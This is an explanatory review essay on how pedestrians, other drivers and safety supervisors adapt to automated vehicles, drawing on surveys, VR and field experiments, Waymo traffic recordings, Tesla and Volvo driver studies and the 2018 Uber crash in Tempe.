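Asking people what they would do is the least realistic test. *Pedestrians' Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars* (Guerra, Dong and Daziano, 2023) asked 1,003 residents of the Philadelphia and Seattle areas to make 12 choices each between crossing in the middle of a block and walking to the nearest traffic signal. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to a scenario in which none, half or all of the cars were driverless. In the last two scenarios, they told respondents that driverless cars stop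 for pedestrians automatically and that people may not be able to tell them from ordinary cars.

Respondents generally said they would feel less safe with driverless cars on the road, but their choices suggested that they might worry less about jaywalking when traffic was light and visibility good. Wide, fast roads still deterred them. This effect is weaker than Millard-Ball predicted, even though the researchers had more or less told people that p was zero. Respondents also preferred slower driverless cars in dense districts to stricter enforcement against jaywalkers, so it would be hard to win support for enforcement, one of Millard-Ball's remedies. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that people may not do what they say they would.

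Virtual reality lets researchers observe crossing decisions instead of asking about them, but the results conflict. In a Dutch experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019), which Hulse describes, most participants did not cross in a 2-second gap, whatever the type of vehicle. With a 4-second gap and a vehicle moving at 10 km/h, more than half crossed in front of a conventional car, but most did not cross in front of an automated one. At 20 km/h, at least three-quarters crossed in front of either. In the statistical analysis, the size of the gap predicted people's choices, but the type of vehicle did not.

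More people crossed when the vehicle was faster, possibly because they were judging the gap by distance. A 4-second gap is 22 meters at 20 km/h but only 11 meters at 10 km/h. If people judge by distance on real streets, a safety argument that assumes a minimum gap in seconds may fail when vehicles speed up, even though pedestrians are applying the same rule.

A Canadian experiment by Farooq and colleagues (2018) seemed to show a preference for automated vehicles, but Hulse points out that its participants had priority over the automated vehicle and would have been jaywalking in front of the conventional one. The wider literature is divided. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, in *It's just another car driving*, cite experiments in which pedestrians accepted shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles and others in which they waited until the vehicle had stopped.

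Most of these experiments cannot test the second part of the prediction because they don't follow people as they gain experience. One virtual-reality experiment, presented in 2025, tested the same participants repeatedly while varying the distance, weather, slope and time pressure. Its main published findings are that women perceived more risk than men and that a vehicle coming downhill felt more dangerous than one coming uphill, which leaves open whether the participants grew bolder.

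*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports an experiment with a physical vehicle that supports chicken as a model of how people cross. How often people yielded followed the S-shaped curve that a step-by-step version of the game predicts. People may well negotiate crossings this way, but that doesn't mean they are more assertive with an automated vehicle than with a human driver.

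### Strangers who meet a driverless vehicle

To react naturally, pedestrians should not know they are in an experiment. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat. They fitted the car with visible sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", then drove it up to people on the Stanford campus in early 2015. Cameras recorded 67 encounters, 49 where a parking-lot exit crosses a sidewalk and 18 at a traffic circle full of cyclists. Of the 30 people who agreed to an interview, 26 thought the car was driving itself.

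Nearly everyone crossed normally. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on a day when the driver deliberately drove jerkily and started moving again after a full stop. Some others hesitated or slowed down when the car did this, but most still crossed.

This is good evidence that people can cross without making eye contact with a driver, but a poor test of whether they take advantage of a car that always yields. Pedestrians at the parking-lot exit already had the right of way, so they gained little by being pushy. They also had no earlier encounters from which to learn that this car always yields, and on the day it drove jerkily, it didn't behave like a car that does. The experiment had no comparison group that met the same car with a visible driver, and people on a Silicon Valley campus may be unusually comfortable with automation.

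Madigan and colleagues (2019) analyzed video of people encountering small automated shuttles in France and Greece during trials for the European project CityMobil2. Pedestrians and cyclists generally kept their distance where the street had room, but on narrow stretches some cyclists rode close beside a shuttle instead of waiting.

Hulse observed 330 people around shuttle pods in London, in a space that vehicles and pedestrians shared without separation. She found "diminishing initial boldness" when people crossed in front of a pod. When people and pods passed each other, the people usually gave way. She concluded that they were not taking undue risks and seemed somewhat uncertain and uncomfortable. In her separate survey, 267 respondents did not think pedestrians were any less vulnerable around automated vehicles. She regards this as good news for safety, "at least in the short term".

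The most recent comparison uses ordinary city traffic. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, used 250,000 11-second traffic recordings from six American cities. They selected cases in which a pedestrian's path and a vehicle's path overlapped, then trained one model of pedestrian behavior for encounters with the car that collected the data and another for encounters with all other vehicles. In encounters that the models generated, pedestrians yielded to the data-collection car more often than to other vehicles, reacted to it sooner, and crossed more slowly in front of it.

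The researchers found the difference in yielding by comparing simulated pedestrians, not by counting real ones. The data-collection car carried conspicuous sensors, so pedestrians may have taken it for an automated or test vehicle, but nobody asked them. Pu and colleagues chose dangerous encounters, so their results mostly concern how people escape danger and show less about how willing people are to step into the road.

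### People who meet robotaxis every week

Everyone in the field studies so far was probably new to the vehicles. Nordhoff and colleagues wanted people with experience, so they interviewed 52 residents of American cities where driverless vehicles operate. Of the 34 who said how often they met the vehicles on foot, 12 did so every day and another 14 at least once a week. The interviews, published in 2025, produced these counts:

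| Response to automated vehicles | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious or hesitant | 19 |
| Waiting and letting the vehicle pass | 17 |
| Slowing down to leave it more room | 15 |
| Avoiding, criticizing, protesting against or attacking it | 14 |
| Taking advantage of it | 10 |
| Speeding up to overtake it | 10 |

"Taking advantage" covers cutting the vehicle off, slowing it down, taking its right of way and stepping out in front of it on purpose. One participant described waiting until the last second and then stepping off the curb, which made the vehicle stop. Another had cycled in front of a robotaxi from Cruise, which then ran a driverless fleet, and gradually slowed down until the robotaxi stopped. Both said it was fun, a motive the payoff table doesn't include.

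The counts show how many people brought up each subject, so the 10 in 52 people (19 percent) who mentioned exploiting automated vehicles did not necessarily do it themselves. Some participants were describing what they had seen others do, and the same person could mention both caution and exploitation. The counts also don't measure how often anyone does these things. A person who lets one robotaxi pass and a person who steps in front of one every morning are each counted once. Nordhoff and colleagues warn that they could not check the accounts and that their sample was small and highly educated. At least seven participants came from an online forum for people interested in self-driving cars.

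The interviews are more useful for showing that both reactions occur in the same cities, which matters more for a safety proof than the average does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 pedestrians used to step out 25 meters ahead of a car and the other 10 stepped out 20 meters ahead. With automated vehicles, the 90 now leave 30 meters, while the other 10 have learned to leave 8. The average distance has risen from 24.5 to 27.8 meters, so pedestrians would appear more careful in a study of averages. But an environment assumption that nobody steps out less than 20 meters ahead, which used to hold for everyone, is now false for one pedestrian in ten.

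In the interviews, fifty participants mentioned the sensors as a way to recognize an automated vehicle, and only seven said they could confuse one with something else, such as a mapping car. Pedestrians in these cities could therefore take advantage of automated vehicles before most cars are automated. Participants who trusted the vehicles, or described them as reliable, were more likely to mention people taking advantage of them, and those who distrusted them were more likely to mention caution. Millard-Ball's game predicts this pattern if trust means believing that p is close to zero.

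However, the researchers compared well over a thousand pairs of themes, and some would look significant by chance. Taking advantage of the vehicles was also associated with feeling a lack of control over them. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that this feeling may provoke impatient behavior. If so, some people are acting out of irritation, not because they have worked out that it is safe.

The interviews also covered drivers. One participant said "I can definitely merge in front of that robot car", because it will stop. Seventeen described more frustration or anger on the road, for example when an automated vehicle drove slowly or got stuck, while ten described less, since there is nobody in the vehicle to be angry with. Twelve participants had seen attentive safety operators in test vehicles, but eight had seen Tesla drivers fail to supervise the partial automation. One participant said that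 a Tesla had rear-ended their car on a freeway while its driver was asleep.

### Does the caution wear off?

If people start out wary and grow bolder, studies of first encounters will underestimate how much behavior eventually changes. Some interviewees' comments fit this pattern. One had found the vehicles "a little unsettling" at first but was getting used to them. Another had seen them stop repeatedly and no longer worried about crossing in front of one. Participants who were familiar with the vehicles tended to see them as reliable, and perceived reliability was associated with taking advantage of them. But Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe anyone growing bolder. People who were bold to begin with may have had more encounters.

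The clearest measurements of change over time concern redesigned streets rather than vehicles. Hulse describes a study by Karndacharuk and colleagues (2014), who filmed a street in New Zealand before and after it became a shared space. Vehicles went first in 91 percent of encounters before the change. Pedestrians went first in 52 percent in the first year after it and 53 percent in the second. In a similar comparison in London, Kaparias and colleagues (2016) found that pedestrians accepted shorter gaps in traffic and crossed more slowly after the redesign, though they still did not accept gaps under 3 seconds.

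The planners wanted pedestrians to use more of the street, so this is not behavioral adaptation in the strict sense, and drivers had changed as well. Still, it shows that pedestrians can change their habits substantially within about a year, and that typical behavior can shift while a lower limit holds. At 30 km/h, 3 seconds is 25 meters, so an assumption of at least 20 meters would still have held after the London change. By contrast, pedestrians in Ashford, in southern England, took detours around a shared space to avoid the vehicles.

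Reports from cities with robotaxis in 2026 don't show whether pedestrians leave the vehicles less room than they did a year earlier. Users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that robotaxis are too cautious, that other vehicles cut them off, and that they often brake hard because they yield so much. Passengers can notice these problems but can't tell whether pedestrians have changed how they cross. To find that out, someone would have to film the same crossings repeatedly as the number of robotaxis grew, preferably alongside similar crossings without them.

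### When the vehicle does not yield

Real pedestrians, unlike those in Millard-Ball's model, can be wrong to expect the vehicle to stop. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that robotaxis from Waymo, which runs a driverless service in San Francisco, often did not yield to him at a marked crosswalk near his home. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how he stepped onto the crosswalk, looked at the car and waited to see whether it would stop. In one week Fowler recorded more than a dozen that did not. Waymo's representatives told him that the software is meant to predict whether a pedestrian will actually cross. Fowler replied that the company should not put its prediction ahead of a law that protects pedestrians.

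This test covers one man at one crossing, and one can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many of the cars stopped. But Waymo's explanation suggests how a pedestrian's caution could make the problem worse. If someone pauses to see what the car will do, the software may predict that they won't cross. The car then keeps going, which gives the pedestrian a reason to be more careful next time. A bolder person who keeps walking might get the car to stop, and learn to be less careful.

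In the crosswalk game, p is the chance that the car doesn't stop for somebody who is already committed to crossing. A car that fails to yield to a person waiting at the edge of a crosswalk may be breaking the law, but it could still brake for someone directly in its path. Fowler's test is therefore evidence against the claim that these vehicles always give way, but much weaker evidence that stepping in front of one is dangerous.

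Later disputes are similarly ambiguous. In June 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarized a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo's robotaxis and pedestrians and cyclists. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old girl fell in a San Francisco crosswalk that August as a Waymo vehicle approached. Her father said the vehicle stopped within 13 feet (4 meters) of her and nearly ran her over. Waymo said it would not have hit her, but even if that is true, her father could not have known it at the time.

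A vehicle that tries to yield can't always stop in time. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child who had stepped into the street from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the vehicle had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, as KQED reported in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Nothing indicates that the child expected the vehicle to yield, but the crash illustrates Millard-Ball's condition about braking distance. With the half-second response and the braking of 6 m/s² from the earlier RSS example, a car traveling at 17 mph needs 8.6 meters to stop. Pedestrians who have seen robotaxis stop hundreds of times have mostly seen them stop with room to spare, so they don't learn from experience how much distance a vehicle needs.

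## Do drivers cut in closer on automated vehicles?

Drivers have less to fear from a collision than pedestrians do, so they are probably tempted to go ahead of a cautious car even to save only a few seconds. One resident interviewed in a city with robotaxis was sure of being able to merge in front of one because it would stop. If many drivers think this way, they would probably leave less room when cutting in on automated vehicles.

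*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested this with recordings from Waymo's cars and found that drivers cutting in left a median gap of 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car, compared with 9.57 m in front of human-driven cars. But accepted gaps can differ even if drivers are no bolder around automated vehicles.

### What the recordings show

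Waymo's Open Motion Dataset contains about 104,000 traffic recordings from several American cities, each 9.1 seconds long. The recordings give the positions of the Waymo car and the vehicles around it ten times a second, so researchers can compare cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with cut-ins in front of other vehicles in the same traffic. Alhuraish and colleagues kept the 25,906 recordings in which the Waymo car drove at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds in a row. They wrote a program to find lane changes that ended a short distance ahead of another vehicle. For each one, they measured the gap between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the car behind when the first car entered the lane.

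| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

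The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. If you pick one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo car has the shorter gap about 57 percent of the time.

The share of cut-ins that leave a short gap matters more to a safety argument than the medians do. In front of the Waymo car, 68.0 percent of cut-ins left less than 10 m, compared with 51.8 percent in front of human-driven cars, but a smaller share left less than 5 m. So if developers based a safety argument on shares from human traffic, they would underestimate how often cut-ins leave less than 10 m and slightly overestimate how often they leave less than 5 m.

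The cut-ins on the Waymo car happened in faster traffic, which could have affected the gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases in which the car behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h. This left 291 cut-ins on the Waymo car and 1,007 on other cars, with median gaps of 7.51 m and 9.25 m. Speed doesn't explain most of the difference in medians. They don't report the share of gaps below 5 m for this smaller sample, so the reversal there could still come from slow, dense traffic, where human drivers squeeze into very short gaps.

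The recordings don't show whether drivers cut in on the Waymo car more often. A simple explanation for the smaller number of cut-ins on it is that each recording contains one Waymo car and possibly dozens of others. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many other cars there were and how far they drove. The paper instead attributes the smaller number to the larger gap the Waymo car keeps, which it says offers fewer opportunities. That seems backwards, because a larger gap is easier to enter. In the worked case of the two cars at 15 m/s, it was the rate of close cut-ins that tripled the number of crashes.

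### Could the same drivers produce both medians?

The gap a driver accepts depends on what the driver is willing to take and on what is available. As an invented example, suppose every driver will cut in whenever this leaves at least 6 m to the car behind. That distance would be 4 m half the time and 10 m the other half in front of human-driven cars, and always 8 m in front of the automated car. Drivers would reject the 4 m gaps, so the accepted gap would be 10 m in front of human-driven cars and 8 m in front of the automated one, even though drivers apply the same rule to both.

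Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the extra room the automated car leaves may itself make the shorter accepted gaps possible, and that observation alone can't easily separate this effect from drivers' intentions. Their data include only the gaps drivers accepted. If the data also included the gaps drivers rejected, one could estimate the shortest gap they would accept. A steady following distance would also explain why cut-ins on the Waymo car cluster between 5 and 10 m in the table.

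The explanation affects what developers should do. The paper recommends that automated cars keep at least 2 m more room when a car in the next lane might move over. If drivers have become bolder, the extra room restores some of the margin. But if drivers simply enter any gap that is large enough, the extra room will also lead to more cut-ins.

### A faster car pulls away

A gap of 7.58 m is less alarming if it is growing. In 91.4 percent of the cut-ins on the Waymo car, the Waymo car was not closing in on the entering car. The entering car was a median of 6.9 km/h faster, enough to widen the gap by 1.9 m every second. If both kinds of cut-in continued at their typical speeds, the gap in front of the Waymo car would match the gap in front of the human-driven car after about 2.3 seconds.

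Alhuraish and colleagues instead interpret the speed advantage as a higher closing speed, which implies that drivers expect the Waymo car to make room. That would be right for a car approaching from behind in the Waymo car's lane. But once a faster car is in front, its speed reduces the gap that the car behind needs. With the parameter values from the earlier RSS example, a car at 44.8 km/h needs 11.9 m behind a leader at the same speed but only 8.6 m behind one traveling at 51.7 km/h. The median cut-in leaves about a meter less than 8.6 m, so the Waymo car would still have to respond, though not urgently.

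The paper replays one cut-in as representative, but it is of the more dangerous kind. The other driver enters 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo car and brakes. The gap shrinks to 5.0 m and the time to collision falls to 1.1 seconds before the Waymo car slows enough to recover. This is close to the case that worried the designers of RSS, but the Waymo car was already closing in at 3 m/s when the other car entered, which was true of at most one in eleven cut-ins.

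### Problems with the measurements

Two of the distance measures in the paper can't both match their definitions. The median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 m for the Waymo car and 13.21 m for human-driven cars, in both cases more than the median gap at entry. If both measures are distances between bumpers and the entry is part of the lane change, this is impossible, because the smallest distance over a period can't exceed the distance at any moment within it.

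The excess is 4.5 m for the Waymo car and 3.6 m for the others, both roughly a car's length. The program may have measured the smallest distance between the centers of the cars, or measured over a period that leaves out the entry. Whatever the cause, the two groups differ by only 1.1 m on this measure, against 2.0 m at entry.

The lane changes are also suspiciously quick. Their median duration is 0.6 seconds in both groups, just above the program's 0.5-second minimum, whereas the replayed example takes 2.5 seconds. This may only reflect when the program starts and stops timing, or some of the events may not be real lane changes. Someone would need to watch a sample to find out.

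What the other drivers saw also matters, but the paper doesn't give the recording dates or any information about who was in the driver's seat. Since Waymo's researchers introduced the dataset in 2021, the drives probably took place that year or earlier, when far fewer people had encountered a robotaxi. If an employee sat at the wheel, as was common in test vehicles, some drivers may have thought it was an ordinary car with odd equipment on the roof. If the employee was driving, the recordings don't show how people respond to an automated driving policy.

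Even with perfect measurements, a single set of recordings can't show that drivers learned to leave the Waymo car less room, because they might have done so from the first day. One round of interviews with pedestrians has the same limitation.

### Experiments with a disguised car

Experiments can control how the automated car drives, so that only its appearance differs. Soni, Reddy and colleagues ran such a test for *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), on a quiet road in the Netherlands with 18 men, most of them highly educated. The same professional driver drove a Toyota Prius on every run. On some runs the car had a fake laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and he kept his hands low on the wheel.

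Each participant waited in his own car at the roadside while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand when he judged it too late to pull out in front of it. This gives his critical gap, the smallest gap he would accept. Critical gaps were significantly shorter when the Prius looked automated. After participants read that the car avoids risks and predicts other road users accurately, the average fell further, from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. A warning that the car sometimes fails to detect things had no significant effect, perhaps because participants could see a person inside who might step in.

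Nobody actually pulled out, and lowering a hand carries no risk. But the participants did overtake the Prius, and they again left less room in front of it when it looked automated. On average, they pulled back in 1.7 seconds ahead of it before reading the reassuring text and 1.3 seconds ahead afterwards.

When the participants drove behind the Prius, however, Soni and colleagues found no significant difference in following distance, although their position sensors were not very accurate. They suggest that drivers keep responsibility for the gap when they are behind the automated car, but leave it to the automated car when they are in front. A driver who cuts in ends up in front, so this somewhat supports the idea that drivers leave automated cars less room.

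The 2026 study cites this experiment as evidence of shorter following distances and of drivers exploiting the automated car's defensive policy. The experiment found no shorter following distances. The Prius also drove the same way in both disguises, so there was no special policy to exploit, and participants were acting on their beliefs about automated cars.

Participants may also have learned to cut in closer, but the evidence is slight. Over successive encounters with the automated version, those who followed the Prius for a while before overtaking left less room when pulling back in. They received the written information partway through, which may explain some of this change, and participants who overtook without first slowing down showed no such trend.

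### Does it matter whether drivers can recognize the car?

*Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) reports a Dutch simulator experiment that tested the appearance and driving style of automated cars together. It analyzed 948 occasions on which 95 drivers pulled out from a side road into traffic. In most scenarios, half of the other cars were automated. Defensive automated cars followed the car ahead at 3.5 seconds and aggressive ones at 1.5 seconds. In some scenarios, drivers could tell the automated cars from the rest.

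Reddy (2025), in *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that includes the full analysis, reports that being able to recognize automated cars did not by itself change the gaps that drivers accepted. Nor did driving style by itself. The combination did, as the average critical gaps show:

| | Defensive automated cars | Aggressive automated cars |
|---|---|---|
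| Pulling out in front of a recognizable automated car | 6.15 s | 6.86 s |
| Traffic with unrecognizable automated cars | 6.53 s | 6.31 s |

In traffic without automated cars, the average was 6.43 seconds. So drivers left recognizable automated cars less room if those cars drove defensively and more room if they drove aggressively. When drivers couldn't recognize the automated cars, the effect reversed, possibly because drivers copied the traffic around them.

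This experiment avoids the main weakness of the Waymo comparison. At the intersections, the simulator set the gaps at random between 3 and 10 seconds, regardless of the automated cars' driving style, and recorded the gaps drivers rejected. The drivers must therefore have formed their expectations on the roads leading up to the intersections. They had driven for only about ten minutes, and nobody had told them how the automated cars would behave.

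The difference between 6.15 and 6.86 seconds is about 16 m at the major road's speed limit of 80 km/h, enough to matter to a safety argument. But the difference is between two kinds of automated traffic. The study did not test whether 6.15 seconds is significantly below the 6.43 seconds for human traffic, and it made enough comparisons that one or two significant results could be due to chance. Drivers in a simulator also risk nothing if they misjudge a gap.

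Expectations may explain why other experiments disagree. Trende and colleagues (2019), as described by Reddy, told participants in a German simulator that automated cars avoid collisions. The participants then accepted gaps in front of those cars more often, although all the cars drove alike. In another simulator study, by Fuest and colleagues (2020), marking the automated cars did not affect how often people changed lanes or how closely they followed. A label seems to matter mainly when people already associate it with a way of driving.

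### Following an automated car

More studies have looked at drivers following an automated car, and the evidence that they drive differently is more mixed than later summaries suggest. In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2019), Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues put three cars in a line. The first reproduced speeds recorded on a Californian highway, and the second was either a human-driven car or an automated Chevrolet Bolt from Texas A&M University. The people driving the third car behaved differently behind the Bolt, and the researchers concluded that these drivers felt more comfortable there. Reddy adds that the drivers kept a smaller gap and drove more smoothly.

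Only nine people took part, and the automated car drove differently from the human-driven one. Drivers can safely follow a car more closely if it changes speed gently, whether or not a human is driving it. Beliefs also mattered in a Chinese field experiment, *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (2020). According to a summary by Soni and colleagues, drivers who believed in automated cars followed them more closely, skeptics kept farther back, and neutral drivers made no distinction. The experiment had ten participants, so each group was tiny.

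Recordings of real traffic avoid such small samples. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of Waymo data by Wen and colleagues, which found shorter headways (less time between cars) when a human driver followed an automated car. But *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have been too quick to attribute such differences to changes in driver behavior, and that other factors may contribute.

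Closer following would also make cut-ins riskier. When someone cuts in and the automated car brakes, the driver behind must brake too, and a shorter headway leaves less time to do it. A developer who assumes that drivers follow an automated car at the same distance as they follow a human-driven one could underestimate how often a cut-in leads to the automated car being hit from behind.

### Exploitation and accurate learning

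Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, said in a viral video that when she meets a Waymo at a stop sign, "Even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first." She explained that the cars usually wait longer and that she knows their safety mechanisms will make them stop, as reported in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*. One video can't show how common this is, but it does show how a driver can learn, perhaps correctly, how the cars respond and exploit that to go out of turn.

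Drivers may accept shorter gaps in front of automated cars to save time, or because they have learned, accurately, that these cars make room. A safety proof does not distinguish between these motives. Suppose its environment assumption is that cut-ins leaving less than 10 m occur at most twice per 1,000 km. A driver who cuts in 8 m ahead for either reason adds one to the count, and the automated car has the same 8 m in which to respond. If enough drivers do this, the assumption is false.

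Drivers who exploit automated cars look for the shortest gap that works, so widespread exploitation should produce more very close cut-ins and more that force the automated car to brake. The Waymo recordings show little sign of either. Cut-ins under 5 m made up a smaller share of all cut-ins in front of Waymo cars than in front of human drivers. The Waymo car typically slowed by only 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, about as gently as if it had eased off the accelerator.

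These recordings probably predate most drivers' experience with robotaxis, so they can't rule out that exploitation has since become common. The vehicles may have changed as well. InsideEVs quotes Austin residents who think Waymo cars have become more aggressive, including one who guessed that the increase was 15 percent. If they are right, a driver who still expects a Waymo car to yield at a stop sign could pull out at the same time as the car does.

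## What happens to people whose job is to supervise the automation?

An automated vehicle can also change the behavior of the person supervising it, such as the driver of a partially automated car or a safety driver in a test vehicle. Unlike pedestrians, these supervisors have agreed to pay attention, and some do it for a living. But they see the vehicle work correctly for hours at a time, so they can easily learn that they rarely need to intervene.

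### What a supervisor has to do in time

A safety argument that relies on a supervisor assumes that this person is watching, will notice when the automation fails to deal with a hazard, and will take over in time to avoid a crash. Bloomfield and colleagues cite eight to ten seconds for a comfortable takeover, counted from when an alarm sounds. But a vehicle can't warn anyone about a hazard it hasn't recognized, so the supervisor has to spot the hazard unaided, perhaps with only two or three seconds left to act.

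In that case, the length of each glance away from the road can matter more than the total time spent looking away. Suppose a supervisor looks away for a share s of the time, in glances of L seconds each, and can still avoid a crash by looking up within W seconds of a hazard appearing. If L is longer than W, the chance of looking up too late is

s × (L − W) / L

and otherwise it is zero. With W at 2 seconds, a supervisor who looks away a third of the time in 2-second glances is never too late. One who looks away just as much, but for 6 seconds at a time, is too late for 22 percent of hazards. The formula is generous, because it assumes that people recognize a hazard the moment they look up.

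Developers can film supervisors and measure s and L, but values measured in the first week may no longer hold in the tenth.

### Why reliability wears attention down

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. Raja Parasuraman, who co-wrote that review, had tested this in 1993 with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Their volunteers did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored simulated engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures well whether or not the reliability varied.

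The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this research when it investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it notes that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system tends to make its supervisor more complacent.

Making automation more reliable can therefore cause more crashes if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor has to intervene once every 1,000 km and misses 1 percent of these occasions. That gives one crash per 100,000 km. The developers then make the automation ten times as reliable. If the supervisor still missed 1 percent, there would be one crash per million km. But if the supervisor has relaxed and now misses 20 percent, there is one per 50,000 km, twice as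 many as before the improvement. The risk is greatest at intermediate levels of reliability, where supervisors relax but are still needed. Once the automation needs intervention only once in a million km, it hardly matters whether anyone is watching.

Experiments also suggest that handing control back to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates the main laboratory findings on a computer. In a car, this would mean making people drive at intervals even though they bought a system that drives for them.

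### Drivers followed for a month

Laboratory sessions are too short to show how people change over weeks. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers, therefore lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras and asked them to drive as usual.

In the first of these trials, ten people drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system controls speed and steers within the lane, but the driver must keep hold of the wheel. IIHS reports in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) that after a month, the drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS corrected these figures after finding errors in how it had coded the video. The 17-fold increase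 sounds large partly because drivers seldom take both hands off the wheel. In a later analysis of the same model of car, drivers had both hands off less than 1 percent of the time.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports that later analysis, which covered 29 drivers from the Boston area. It compared the first two weeks with the last two, looking for activities that occupy both eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. Two groups of ten drivers did these things more with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks than in the first two. Throughout the study, the remaining nine were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system.

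It is unclear why those nine were so distracted from the start, even though Volvo had just updated their cars with more insistent reminders to hold the wheel. The researchers had also changed how they recruited and trained drivers. They chose this group for its highway mileage and emphasized the system's benefits in training, whereas earlier groups had heard more about its limitations. The reminders may have had no effect, or the training may have outweighed them.

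In all three groups, drivers were more distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. This may be partly because people switch the system on when the road is easy, and they might be more willing to eat or pick up a phone there anyway. But that doesn't as easily explain why two of the groups became more distracted with practice.

### Learning the reminders

Most partially automated cars try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how drivers respond to these reminders over time. They lent each of 14 people a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before, and 12 were men. Tesla's system, Autopilot, inferred attention from small forces on the steering wheel. Its reminders began with a silent message on the screen, then added tones. If the driver still did not respond,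 the system slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarizes how this changed between the first week and the fourth:

| | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
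|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | up 26% |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | down 64% |

As the month went on, drivers spent more time around the reminders looking away from the road and doing other things. They also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder stopped. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people had learned how the sequence works and found windows in which they could do something else. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would instead conclude that its drivers had become much more attentive.

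The researchers coded behavior only during the reminders and for ten seconds before and after each one, so the study does not show how attentive drivers were for the rest of the drive. About half of the reminders also went to drivers with at least one hand on the wheel. Still, the two trends together are hard to explain as a return to watching the road.

The system locked drivers out 16 times, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same one of the 14 drivers. Three others accounted for the remaining four, and ten had none. An average would hide the driver whose supervision was by far the least reliable.

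### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's software was driving, and a trained operator sat behind the wheel.

Uber had no formal safety plan, according to the NTSB, but the vehicle's design shows how much the company relied on the operator. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking too abruptly, the software held off braking for one second. Uber chose this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary maneuvers. The operator was meant to take over during that second, but got no alert that it had begun. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car only gradually.

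Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

So the safety of a pedestrian whom the software misjudged depended on a person who had to watch the road continuously, with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The same person also had to log unusual events on a tablet. This is what happened in the last six seconds:

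| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 s | The sensors first detect the pedestrian, but the software takes her for a vehicle |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a curve, and she is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 s | The software recognizes an emergency and holds off braking |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
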